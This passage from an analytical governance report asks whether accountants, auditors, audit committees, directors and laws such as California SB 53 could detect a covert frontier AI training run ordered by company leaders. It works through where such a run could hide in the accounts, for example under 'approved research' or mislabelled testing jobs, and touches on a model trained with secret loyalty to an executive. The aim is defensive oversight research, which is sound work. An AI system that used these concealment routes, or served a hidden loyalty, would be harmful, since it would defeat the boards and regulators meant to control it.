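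Investors watch the gross margin because it suggests how much of each additional sale will be left for research and other costs. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, estimated Anthropic's second-quarter margin at about 44%. It calculated that a margin below 35% would reduce the company's fair value by 70 to 81%. Managers therefore have a strong reason to keep costs out of the serving category, even if they have nothing else to hide.

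They also have some room to do so, because the same chips can do both kinds of work. A company may keep chips ready for busy hours and run experiments on them at night, or test a model that customers are already using to improve the next one. Someone has to decide how to divide the cost. Downing describes the share of computing that went to Anthropic's customers as an estimate.

Each $1 billion of costs reclassified from serving to research would have raised Anthropic's first-half margin by about six percentage points. Recording a $700 million covert run as customer service would have lowered the margin from 85% to 81%, while recording it as research would have left the margin unchanged. Leaders would probably prefer the research label for that reason alone. But an analyst who suspected them of inflating the margin would search the research category for misplaced serving costs and might find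 the covert run by accident.

Anthropic also reports its compute efficiency, which it defines as revenue divided by total computing expense. According to Tully, this rose from 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Moving costs between serving and research doesn't affect the ratio, because it counts all computing. The ratio doesn't help find a training run on capacity the company has already committed to pay for, because the run doesn't change the expense. It doesn't change the revenue either if the chips come from research.

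### Accounting for every chip-hour

Finance staff could get around the missing invoice by checking chip-hours instead of dollars. They would start with everything the company paid for and subtract the uses they could explain:

residual = chip-hours paid for − customer use − approved research − idle time

Suppose a company pays for one million chips for a full quarter. A quarter has 2,190 hours, so that is 2.19 billion chip-hours. The other figures in the table are invented, although the customers' share is close to a third, slightly more than at Anthropic.

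| Item | Million chip-hours | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for | 2,190 | Assumed to be exact |
| Customer use | 700 | 5%, or 35 million |
| Approved research | 1,100 | 2%, or 22 million |
| Idle time and repairs | 350 | 10%, or 35 million |
| Residual | 40 | 54 to 92 million |

If the three errors are unrelated, they combine to √(35² + 22² + 35²), or about 54 million chip-hours. If they all go in the same direction, they add up to 92 million. A residual of 40 million could therefore come entirely from measurement error.

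The 145,000-chip frontier run would take 14.5% of the company's capacity, or about 318 million chip-hours in the quarter. If nobody assigned those hours to another category, the residual would rise to about 358 million, far more than the errors could explain.

A project of 10²⁵ FLOP would be harder to notice. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, it takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 0.3% of the total. The possible error in customer use alone is five times as large. Even if every other figure were exact, finance staff would have to know customer use to within 1% to notice the project.

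Estimating customer use from sales may produce an error of more than 5%. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue rose about 1,300% in a year while its cost of serving customers rose 135%, so that cost fell from about 88 cents per dollar of sales to 15. An analyst who applied the previous year's ratio to the new sales would have overestimated the cost roughly sixfold. Counting the hours that chips spent serving customers would be much safer.

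The amount paid for is also inexact. If a new site with 100,000 chips opens a week later than the records indicate, the total is wrong by 16.8 million chip-hours, more than twice the size of the smaller project. Chips also differ in speed. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, as Forlini reports, so its staff would have to convert them to a common unit or calculate each type separately.

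### Where a hidden run could go in the calculation

Leaders would presumably try to assign a covert run to one of the explained categories. Recording the 145,000-chip run as idle time would raise that category from 350 million chip-hours to 668 million, or 31% of all the chip-hours the company paid for. If the company was also buying expensive short-term computing at the time, it would have trouble explaining why nearly a third of its chips were idle. Recording the run as customer use would increase that category by 45% without any matching sales.

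Approved research is the most convenient category for hiding a covert run, because no revenue has to match it and outsiders expect it to vary. The test works only if the figure for approved research comes from the project approvals. If finance staff add up all the jobs labeled "research," the total will include the covert run and the residual will stay at 40 million. If they compare those jobs with project approvals totaling 1.1 billion chip-hours, they will find an excess of 318 million. Even this comparison fails if the board has approved a single block of 1.5 billion chip-hours for research of any kind, since the run would fit inside it.

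Finance staff could improve the test by applying it to smaller groups of chips over shorter periods. Spread over six weeks, the 7-million-chip-hour project would occupy about 6,900 chips, which is 0.7% of the company's chips but 14% of a 50,000-chip cluster. A covert team could spread its work over many clusters to stay below the margin of error in each, but the chips would then have to exchange data over long distances.

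### Who has the numbers

The figures for this test would come from several departments. Finance staff have the contracts and bills, and the commercial service team can measure customer use. The staff who plan compute allocation know what leaders approved for research, and data-center staff record repairs and idle machines. A finance analyst would normally get dollar totals from the other teams and have to request chip-hours. The chief financial officer can demand all four figures, but usually reports to the chief executive.

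Anthropic's prospectus and July snapshot, and OpenAI's quarterly reviews of each team's computing budget, are good evidence that AI companies track parts of this. Anthropic's orchestration software should also let it collect the job records in one place.

None of this evidence shows that either company compares all the chip-hours it pays for with the projects its leaders or directors have approved. The July snapshot covered only one week of research computing, and the prospectus gives expenses in dollars. The employees who run the orchestration software and plan the allocation are best placed to make the full comparison, but at most companies they work for the executives whose projects they would be checking.

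## What financial auditors and audit committees check

Outside auditors are more independent of a company's executives than its finance staff are. At a listed US company, they answer to the audit committee, whose independent directors hire them, set their fees and can replace them. Auditors can ask for any record that supports the accounts, so they would probably come across the cost of a $700 million training run. But they check whether the accounts are right, and the accounts can be right even when a training run is covert.

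### What an audit opinion covers

In an audit opinion, an accounting firm states whether a company's financial statements are fair "in all material respects" under the accounting rules. The firm aims for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that neither error nor fraud has made the statements materially wrong. It gives no view on whether the company spent its money wisely or whether the directors knew what they were paying for.

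Auditors break each figure into claims they can test. For the $19.18 billion that OpenAI recorded as research and development in 2025, they would check that the company incurred the costs and left none out. They would also check that the amounts were accurate and recorded in the right year and category.

Auditors can ask a large supplier to confirm what a company spent with it and still owes. Zitron reports that OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of all its costs, and that OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. Microsoft could confirm both figures in one letter. It couldn't confirm that $10.59 billion of the expenses belonged under research and $6.05 billion under the cost of revenue, because that depends on what OpenAI ran on the chips.

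### How big an error has to be

Auditors ignore errors that aren't material, meaning there is no substantial likelihood that a reasonable reader of the accounts would consider them important. To turn this into a number, auditors commonly start with 5% of profit before tax. If profit is negative or erratic, they may use 0.5 to 1% of revenue or total costs instead. For OpenAI in 2025, the choice makes a big difference:

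| Starting figure | Amount | Percentage | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.07 billion | 1% | $131 million |
| Total costs | $34 billion | 1% | $340 million |
| Operating loss | $20.92 billion | 5% | $1.05 billion |
| Net loss before outside owners' share | $60.35 billion | 5% | $3.02 billion |

A $700 million error would be material by the first two measures and immaterial by the others. The net loss is a poor guide because it includes a $41.55 billion change in the value of financial instruments, connected with OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Auditors would probably treat the error as material, because revenue or total costs would be a more natural benchmark for a company with losses this large.

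The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States, doesn't let them stop at a percentage. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts 5% as a first step, but warns that relying on it alone has no basis in accounting literature or law. A smaller error can be material if, for example, it:

- hides a change in earnings or another trend
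- turns a loss into a profit
- affects compliance with regulations or loan terms
- increases managers' pay
- conceals an unlawful transaction

The bulletin gives the views of SEC staff and isn't a rule. OpenAI was still privately held in 2025, so its accounts serve only as an example here.

The category of a cost can matter even when the total is correct, as when a company records the cost of a research run as a cost of serving customers and so changes its gross margin. The SEC staff give the example of a company that overstates its revenue and expenses by the same amount, which leaves its earnings correct but makes its accounts materially misleading.

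### How auditors sample

A company the size of OpenAI makes too many payments for auditors to check them all. They examine the largest individually and sample the rest. In a common method, they treat every dollar as a separate item and choose dollars at random, so an invoice for $10 million is ten times as likely to be selected as one for $1 million.

The sample size depends on the total error the auditors are willing to miss, which they set below the materiality threshold to leave some room for undetected errors. Suppose they take 75% of $340 million, or $255 million. That is 1.33% of OpenAI's research expense. If 1.33% of the dollars were wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* dollars would contain none of them is (1 − 0.0133)ⁿ. To bring this down to 5%, they need a sample of about:

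3 × $19.18 billion ÷ $255 million ≈ 226 dollars

Auditors would select one dollar for every $85 million of expense. The $20 million chip rental from the previous section would have about a 24% chance of being selected. If a $700 million run were spread over hundreds of small invoices, auditors would select about eight of its dollars on average, and their chance of missing it entirely would be less than one in a thousand.

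Auditors don't always sample well. Thomson Reuters' *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey* lists audit sampling and internal control testing among the areas where inspectors most often found faults in audits of listed companies and other public interest entities.

Even a perfect sample would leave the main problem, which is that the run's purchases are genuine. An auditor who picked one of its invoices would find an order placed with a real supplier and evidence that the supplier had delivered the chips. If the run used committed capacity, she would find the ordinary monthly cloud bill.

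### A correct entry for a secret project

Training a new model is research and development. If the company records the cost as such, in the right amount and the right year, there is no misstatement, even if the run cost $3 billion. The auditor therefore has no error to assess for materiality. The auditor also has no reason to ask whether the board knew the purpose of the run, because the answer wouldn't change any figure in the accounts.

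An auditor might ask what a large invoice was for. The chief financial officer could truthfully answer "a restricted research project," and the auditor would probably accept that. She can verify everything she needs for her audit opinion without knowing what the project is meant to produce.

Leaders therefore have a legal advantage if they can keep the accounting honest. They risk an accounting offense when they falsify something or profit personally.

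Listed companies must keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and "in reasonable detail," meaning the level of detail that would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. This duty has no materiality threshold, and the SEC bulletin warns that even small intentional misstatements can be unlawful. A made-up invoice would clearly break the rule, while a false project name in the scheduler is a less clear case because a job log isn't normally an accounting record. But if the finance department uses the log to divide computing costs between research and customer service, a false name can lead to a false entry in the books.

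Executives are legally prohibited from lying to auditors about anything material. At the end of an audit, they usually sign a letter stating that they have handed over all financial records and board minutes and disclosed any fraud they know of. A chief executive whose company recorded the cost of a secret training run correctly might be able to sign this letter truthfully. But telling the auditor that the chips used for the run had been serving customers could still be illegal, even if no entry in the books was false.

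The chief executive's personal interests are a further risk for him. US rules require listed companies to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest. If he secretly owned part of the cloud provider that rented out the chips for $20 million, the company would have to disclose the deal, even though it would be only 0.06% of costs at a company like OpenAI. The same would probably apply if he passed the finished model to another of his businesses.

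Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act requires an auditor who discovers an illegal act to inform management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. This duty applies even if the act has no material effect on the accounts. Directors can therefore learn about a covert run without depending on the chief executive, but only if the leaders have broken the law and the auditor notices.

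### Who finds fraud

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, is the largest body of evidence on how companies discover fraud. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal auditors found 15%, managers found 13% through reviews, and external auditors found no more than 3%.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to external auditors. The median loss was $104,000, which is far too small to be material at a large company, so auditors don't look for errors of that size. The frauds they found had a median loss of $334,000, compared with $138,000 for those found through tips. The study also covers only discovered frauds committed for personal enrichment, so a covert run meant to gain power or get around a cautious board might not count.

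Still, the results give little reason to rely on audits to expose executives. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before discovery, compared with eight months for frauds by ordinary employees. The six-week covert project would be long over by then, although the finished model and some records might remain. More than half of all the frauds happened because controls were missing or someone overrode them.

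Employees provided 55% of the tips, and vendors provided 11%. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel such as a hotline most often went to their direct supervisor, who received 32% of these reports. At an AI company, that supervisor may report, a few levels up, to the person who ordered the run.

### WorldCom

The best-known discovery by internal auditors came at WorldCom, a large American phone company, where an executive tried to stop them. They found that the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had told staff to record $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as long-term assets in 2001 and early 2002. The costs were payments to other carriers for using their networks. Recording them as assets made the company look profitable when it was losing money.

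Cynthia Cooper, who led internal audit at WorldCom, began looking into the company's capital spending in the spring of 2002. Her team found large amounts labeled "prepaid capacity" that nobody could explain. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, asked her to postpone the audit by several months. She refused and took it to the chairman of the audit committee. One of her auditors, Gene Morse, had obtained broad access to the accounting system, and he searched it partly at night to avoid attracting attention. In June the controller admitted to Cooper that he had no support for the entries. WorldCom announced the misstatement on June 25 and filed for bankruptcy the next month.

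WorldCom's external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts for 2001 without access to some entries that Morse could see. An investigation for WorldCom's board later found that the company had refused Andersen's requests for access to its general ledger, the main record of all its accounts, and that Andersen hadn't told the audit committee about the refusals.

Investigators looking for a covert training run would need independent access to the original records just as much as Cooper's team did. But their job might be harder, because WorldCom's entries were false and the controller couldn't justify them under any accounting rule. If an AI company had recorded a training run correctly, its controller could answer questions about it by producing the contract and the invoice.

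### Controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month after WorldCom's announcement. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must now certify every quarterly and annual report. They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud, however small, that involves management. Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year. Under Section 404(b), the outside auditor of a larger company gives a separate opinion on those controls.

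Under SEC rules, a company's controls over financial reporting are supposed to prevent or detect unauthorized use of its assets that could materially affect its accounts. Chips are assets whether the company owns or leases them, so the rules seem to cover a covert run that management hasn't authorized. But a run approved by the chief executive is normally authorized, because management, which includes the chief executive, can authorize the use of assets.

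The board could change this by reserving some decisions for itself, such as approval of any job above ten million chip-hours. A chief executive who started a larger job without asking would then be overriding a control. The company's auditor might still consider the override outside an audit of financial reporting. In 2024 a federal judge in the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company, ruled that "internal accounting controls" in a related law don't include cybersecurity controls. The same reasoning could exclude limits on who may start a training job.

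Under current rules, newly listed companies also have until their second annual report to include management's assessment of controls and the auditor's opinion on them. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so if its financial year ends in December, both would first appear in early 2028.

The auditor's opinion on Anthropic's controls could come much later, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring one only from "large accelerated filers". Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings* reports that a company would need 60 months of public reporting to get this status, up from 12. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions* reports that the minimum market value of publicly held shares would rise from $700 million to $2 billion. Anthropic is far above either figure, but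 the 60-month requirement would delay its first audit of controls until early 2032. Management's own assessment would still begin in 2028.

The SEC's proposal aims to encourage more companies to go public by making it cheaper. The law firm Cleary (2026) points out that very large companies would get this kind of relief for the first time. Law professor Georgiev (2026) objects that the proposal would make such relief the default for about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analyzed, although Congress meant it to be a temporary on-ramp. The proposal was still pending in late October.

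The delay probably matters little for a covert run on chips the company has already paid for, since auditors testing financial controls may never examine the job scheduler. It matters more for a team that needs new suppliers and payments, because auditors would test who can approve them.

### What an audit committee can demand

An audit committee can investigate without waiting for the auditors to find something. Its members have the general rights of directors to information, and they can hire their own lawyers and technical experts at the company's expense. They must also set up a confidential channel for employees' complaints about accounting and auditing. An engineer who suspects a secret training run might not think of it as an accounting matter, so it would help if the committee stated that the channel covers undisclosed use of computing power.

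The committee could also pay an accounting firm for "agreed-upon procedures," in which the firm carries out specific checks and reports the results without giving an opinion. For example, the firm could compare the quarter's 100 largest computing jobs with the projects the board has approved. No materiality threshold would apply, so the firm would report an unapproved $28 million post-training job just as it would a $700 million run.

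These powers are useful only if the committee's members are independent enough to use them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as "controlled" under Nasdaq rules, meaning that one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Controlled companies don't need a majority of independent directors on the board, but they do need a fully independent audit committee. A newly listed company has a year to complete that committee, so Anthropic's deadline is November 2027.

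Independent audit committee members may not receive consulting fees from the company, among other restrictions, but the people who run the company can still help elect them. At Anthropic, the president chairs the board and the chief executive sits on it. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes for the rest. A committee member chosen by the trust has less reason to fear the chief executive than one chosen by the founders, but founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

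### Internal audit at AI companies

An audit committee meets only a few times a year, so it needs someone to check between meetings. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, but has proposed giving new listings up to five years to set up a team. The internal auditors' professional body wants the SEC to reject the proposal (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*). Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not require internal auditors.

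In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose an internal audit that covers much more than the accounts. The auditors would report directly to the board and examine the models, the technical systems around them and how the company makes decisions. Their checks on logging and access controls are the most relevant to a covert run. Gomez and colleagues expect these checks to be cheaper than testing the models, because ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills.

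Under one proposal, the company would keep a chief audit executive in-house and bring in outside specialists as needed. This keeps the most sensitive material inside the company, while the outside specialists make the findings more credible. Engineers who move into internal audit would need a cooling-off period before they examined controls they had helped design.

Internal auditors should in principle have access to everything they need, but sharing a model's weights is dangerous. Gomez and colleagues suggest dividing access. General auditors would see policies, staff records and financial records, and technical auditors would examine models and logs in a secure environment from which they can't copy anything. If management refuses access to technical records, the auditors should say openly that they can offer only limited assurance, so that directors at least know about the gap. Andersen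 did not tell WorldCom's audit committee about a similar gap.

The covert project could start and finish between two audits, because companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Even a quick special review takes six to eight weeks. Continuous auditing, in which software checks records as they come in, would suit job logs much better. It could flag a large job with no matching approval on the first day, but someone would have to keep the infrastructure team from tampering with the software.

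In the method that Gomez and colleagues describe, auditors list the company's main risks, make an inventory of everything they could audit, and propose a yearly plan for the board to approve. A project that nobody has declared won't be in the inventory. The paper's sample list of risks includes unauthorized internal use of an unreleased model and theft of the weights by a foreign state, with illustrative scores of 8 and 15 respectively. It doesn't include unauthorized training, so a board worried about its own executives would need to add that risk.

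In another example in the paper, auditors find that staff deleted key data under the normal retention rules before anyone could investigate an incident. They recommend keeping such records longer, say for 90 days. If the hypothetical company kept its job logs for 90 days instead of 30, a quarterly check could cover the whole quarter.

This is a design, and there is little sign that any frontier company has fully adopted it. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that companies' existing checks extend beyond narrow technical matters to how the whole company is run. They also cite doubts raised in earlier work about whether internal auditors can stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

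Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent safety audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Safety auditors have more reason than financial auditors to ask what a training run was for, but they will miss a covert run if they rely on the developer's own list of models.

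## What boards are told and what the law puts on record

Anthropic, OpenAI and many other large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a director can demand to see a company's original records instead of relying on its own list of models. But directors are unlikely to do this unless they already suspect something, and most of what they know about the company comes from the executives they would be checking.

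### A director's right to look

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* makes the board responsible for managing the company or directing those who do. Section 220(d), which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives each director the right to examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to her position, even without her colleagues' support. If management refuses, she can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the company has to prove that her purpose is improper. *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?* (Manwaring, 2016) describes this access as "virtually unfettered."

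Stockholders can see much less. They can usually get board minutes, the materials directors received before making decisions, and the annual accounts. To get other specific records, they must show a compelling need by clear and convincing evidence. If leaders never told the board about a training run, the minutes and board materials will not mention it, so a stockholder who inspected the records would probably find no sign of it.

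Even with a much broader right to information, a director has to know what to ask for. Suppose a director of the hypothetical company asks the chief executive for a list of current training runs. The covert team has labeled its project as testing, so the list omits it. She would do better to ask the scheduling engineers for every job in the past quarter that used more than 1,000 chips, whatever its label. To ask for that, she would have to know that the scheduler exists, that people can mislabel jobs, and that the company deletes its detailed logs after 30 days. A director who came from banking or public policy might not know any of this.

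She could also ask the chief executive at a board meeting whether the company is training any model the board doesn't know about. That takes no technical knowledge. A chief executive who has so far only kept quiet would have to tell the truth, refuse to answer, or lie in front of colleagues who may know the answer is false.

### Relying on officers' reports

Directors of a large company can't check everything themselves, so Section 141(e) fully protects them from liability when they rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers and employees. The law firm Skadden (2014) considers this an important and appropriate comfort for conscientious directors.

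The protection also gives directors little legal reason to check a plausible report. If the hypothetical company's directors read that testing had used ten million chip-hours and honestly believed it, they would have done nothing wrong. The chief executive who misled them might well have breached his own duties, but he could be held liable only if someone discovered the deception.

### The duty to set up a reporting system

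Since a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company, Delaware courts have required directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the business. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and Weiden, explains that directors must try to set up a system that keeps them informed about legal compliance and other key risks. They must also not ignore clear warnings of wrongdoing, which the courts call red flags.

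In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's lawsuit proceed after three customers of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell died in a listeria outbreak. The stockholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring management to report on food safety, which left management to decide what the board heard. Management had given the directors favorable information but, according to the complaint, had withheld reports that presented a much different picture.

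Blue Bell's directors had pointed to government inspections and the company's safety manuals. The court answered that following routine food regulations didn't mean the board had its own system for monitoring safety. According to JD Supra, the court thought the oversight duty "would be a chimera" if management could choose whether to report on something so essential. By the same reasoning, an AI company's board shouldn't depend on the chief executive to bring up large training runs, and filing safety reports with a regulator wouldn't make up for the lack of a system for reporting to the board.

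Officers have a similar duty within their own areas, as the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's. A finance chief who discovered a large amount of unexplained computing could therefore have a legal reason to tell the board, even if the chief executive preferred otherwise.

But courts judge whether directors tried to oversee the company, and a flawed monitoring system can be enough to meet that duty. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims against Boeing's directors and officers over a panel that blew off one of its planes in flight. The board had two committees monitoring safety and discussed safety at every meeting. Stockholders cited years of reports about safety violations as red flags, but the court thought the reports might show that the system was working. Yim and colleagues explain that a warning counts as a red flag only if directors saw it, it showed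 clearly that they needed to act, and it pointed to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. A somewhat high figure for testing in a quarterly computing report would be unlikely to qualify.

How these duties apply to AI is also uncertain. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) found that no Delaware court had yet decided a Caremark claim about AI risk. A covert run might break no specific law and cause no disaster, which would make a claim even harder. Caremark claims of any kind rarely reach trial. A Columbia Law School blog post by Yehonatan Shiman describes a July 2025 case against Meta's directors as perhaps the first involving a public company director to do so.

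### What OpenAI's directors learned, and how

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." Employees threatened to quit, and he was back within days. Former directors and executives have since given details, some under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board hadn't known about ChatGPT's launch in advance and learned of it on Twitter. She repeated this in video testimony played at the trial two years later. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner had seen screenshots of ChatGPT online and wasn't surprised that nobody had told her, because she was used to the board not being very informed.

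OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied to the podcast that the company was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues" and referred to an independent review of Altman's firing (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He did not deny her account of the launch in the quoted reply. But ChatGPT used a version of GPT-3.5, a family of models that OpenAI had already offered to software developers, so the directors had missed a product launch but not necessarily the training of a new model.

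Toner also said on the podcast that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, reports that directors were surprised to learn he personally owned the $175 million fund. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said Altman had no financial interest in the fund. In 2024 it transferred control to someone else. It is well established that Altman legally owned the fund, but less clear that he stood to profit from it.

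The remaining episodes involve safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee that was supposed to approve new uses of their most advanced models. Hagey reports that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India before the committee had approved it, and Altman didn't inform the board, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. When reports of the test appeared in 2024, Microsoft denied running it without approval, then confirmed that it had. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the episode among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.

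Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that, in another incident, Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety committee. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. If she is right, even a senior executive responsible for the technology, who was able to ask the lawyers herself, could get a false account of whether a model needed review.

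Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that Altman hadn't been forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. Altman acknowledged on the stand that he had heard people call him deceptive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected the suit in May 2026. The suit was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors.

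Several of these witnesses had fallen out with Altman, and none of them described a secret training run. But their accounts are fairly consistent, and the disagreement over GPT-4 is especially relevant to covert runs. The directors had received a specific answer about that model, and it was wrong. Toner could correct it because the joint committee had made its own decision and Altman didn't control what its members remembered.

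The board also depended on insiders for documents. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo about Altman that included screenshots. He testified that he sent it only to the independent directors because they were the ones he had been talking to. A director without Sutskever's position in the company would have had trouble compiling it.

### Who can remove a director

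In a typical Delaware company, holders of a majority of the votes can dismiss a director without giving a reason. A director who investigates the chief executive therefore has to consider whether the chief executive, or someone close to him, controls those votes.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove most of the directors, known as Class T directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single Class F share, but those votes don't apply to the Class T seats. Neither the trust's special shares nor the Class F share has any economic value.

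The chief executive therefore can't normally use the founders' votes to remove a Class T director. Under Delaware's default rules, the Class T directors could outvote the others to order an investigation, require board approval for large training runs or replace the chief executive. Any one of them could also demand the scheduler log under Section 220(d).

The board's chair is the chief executive's sister, so a director who suspected him of something might prefer to raise it first with the other Class T directors. In *Marchand*, the court doubted that a director who owed his career to the chief executive's family could decide impartially whether to sue that executive, and a family tie is an even stronger reason for doubt.

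The trust can choose directors, but neither the trust nor the directors automatically know what is running on the company's chips. The prospectus describes the trustees as experts in areas such as AI safety and national security, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, it might appoint independent directors who wouldn't think to compare the largest computing jobs with the approved projects.

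Employees can also limit what a board does, as OpenAI's directors discovered when they dismissed Altman. At Anthropic, employees have their own class of voting shares for a limited set of matters. To act against a popular chief executive, a board would need evidence that could persuade the staff.

Google DeepMind is part of a larger company, Alphabet, whose directors also oversee internet search, advertising and cloud computing. A $700 million training run would be less than 0.2% of Alphabet's annual revenue of more than $400 billion, so the directors would have less reason to discuss it. But the laboratory's leaders would have to hide the run from Alphabet's executives and from the Google staff who operate the data centers. The head of the laboratory would therefore find it harder to keep such a secret than the head of Alphabet would.

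Independent directors have the least power when one person controls the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Musk holds one at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so Delaware's rules don't govern its board. If Musk hid a run from SpaceX's directors, it would be covert in the sense used here, but directors who discovered it and objected would be challenging someone who could replace them. They could still resign in protest, or go to a regulator if he had broken the law.

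### Laws that require a written account

Some AI laws require companies to tell a government or the public about their most powerful models. The table lists the duties most relevant to a hidden run. As in the earlier example, the dollar figures assume 40% utilization during pretraining and $2 per chip-hour.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
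| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Approximate computing cost | $140 million | $140 million | $14 million |
| Company size for the main duties | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Any |
| Main written duties | Safety framework, release reports, summaries of internal-use risk | Safety framework | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks |
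| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The example frontier run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is above all three thresholds. If the six-week covert project pretrained a new model, it would use about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but far below the other two. Under SB 53, developers count the compute used for the original training and any later changes together. A secretly fine-tuned version of an existing frontier model would therefore also be a frontier model, even if the fine-tuning took only a few hours.

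SB 53 affects a company's leaders mainly by requiring summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, due quarterly or on another reasonable schedule. Leaders hiding a powerful model could otherwise say nothing about it. Now someone at the company has to write a document about the risks of its internal models, and leaving one out could make the document misleading. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

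The exception could protect a compliance officer who writes the summary without knowing about the hidden model, but not a chief executive who knowingly gives her an incomplete list. Any colleague who knew about the model and saw the summary would know it was incomplete. But few colleagues may see it, since the summaries are exempt from California's public records law and developers can submit them confidentially, as Plural Policy notes. A director could demand a copy from the company and compare it with the job logs.

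SB 53 doesn't require developers to report the start of a training run. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that developers must publish a report on a new model before making the model available to third parties, so a model that never leaves the company doesn't trigger this duty. For internal use, developers must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, but leaders who never had the hidden model assessed might argue there was nothing to summarize.

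One weakness in that argument is that, according to Latham & Watkins, a developer's published safety framework must also explain how the company governs internal use and secures the weights of unreleased models. Leaders who exempted a secret model from those rules would probably violate their own framework, and a statement that the company had followed it would be false.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a report on training itself. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and it exempts research and development before then. The Act's introduction suggests that the most powerful models should always be subject to the relevant duties, so lawyers could disagree about whether the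 Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

None of these laws would reliably reveal a run's purpose. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. An assessment of whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks could easily miss its secret loyalty to the chief executive.

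The fines also differ greatly. California's maximum for a single violation is about 0.14% of the cost of the $700 million example run, too little to deter a leader willing to spend that much in secret. The EU maximum for a company with $30 billion in annual revenue would be about $900 million, more than the cost of the run.

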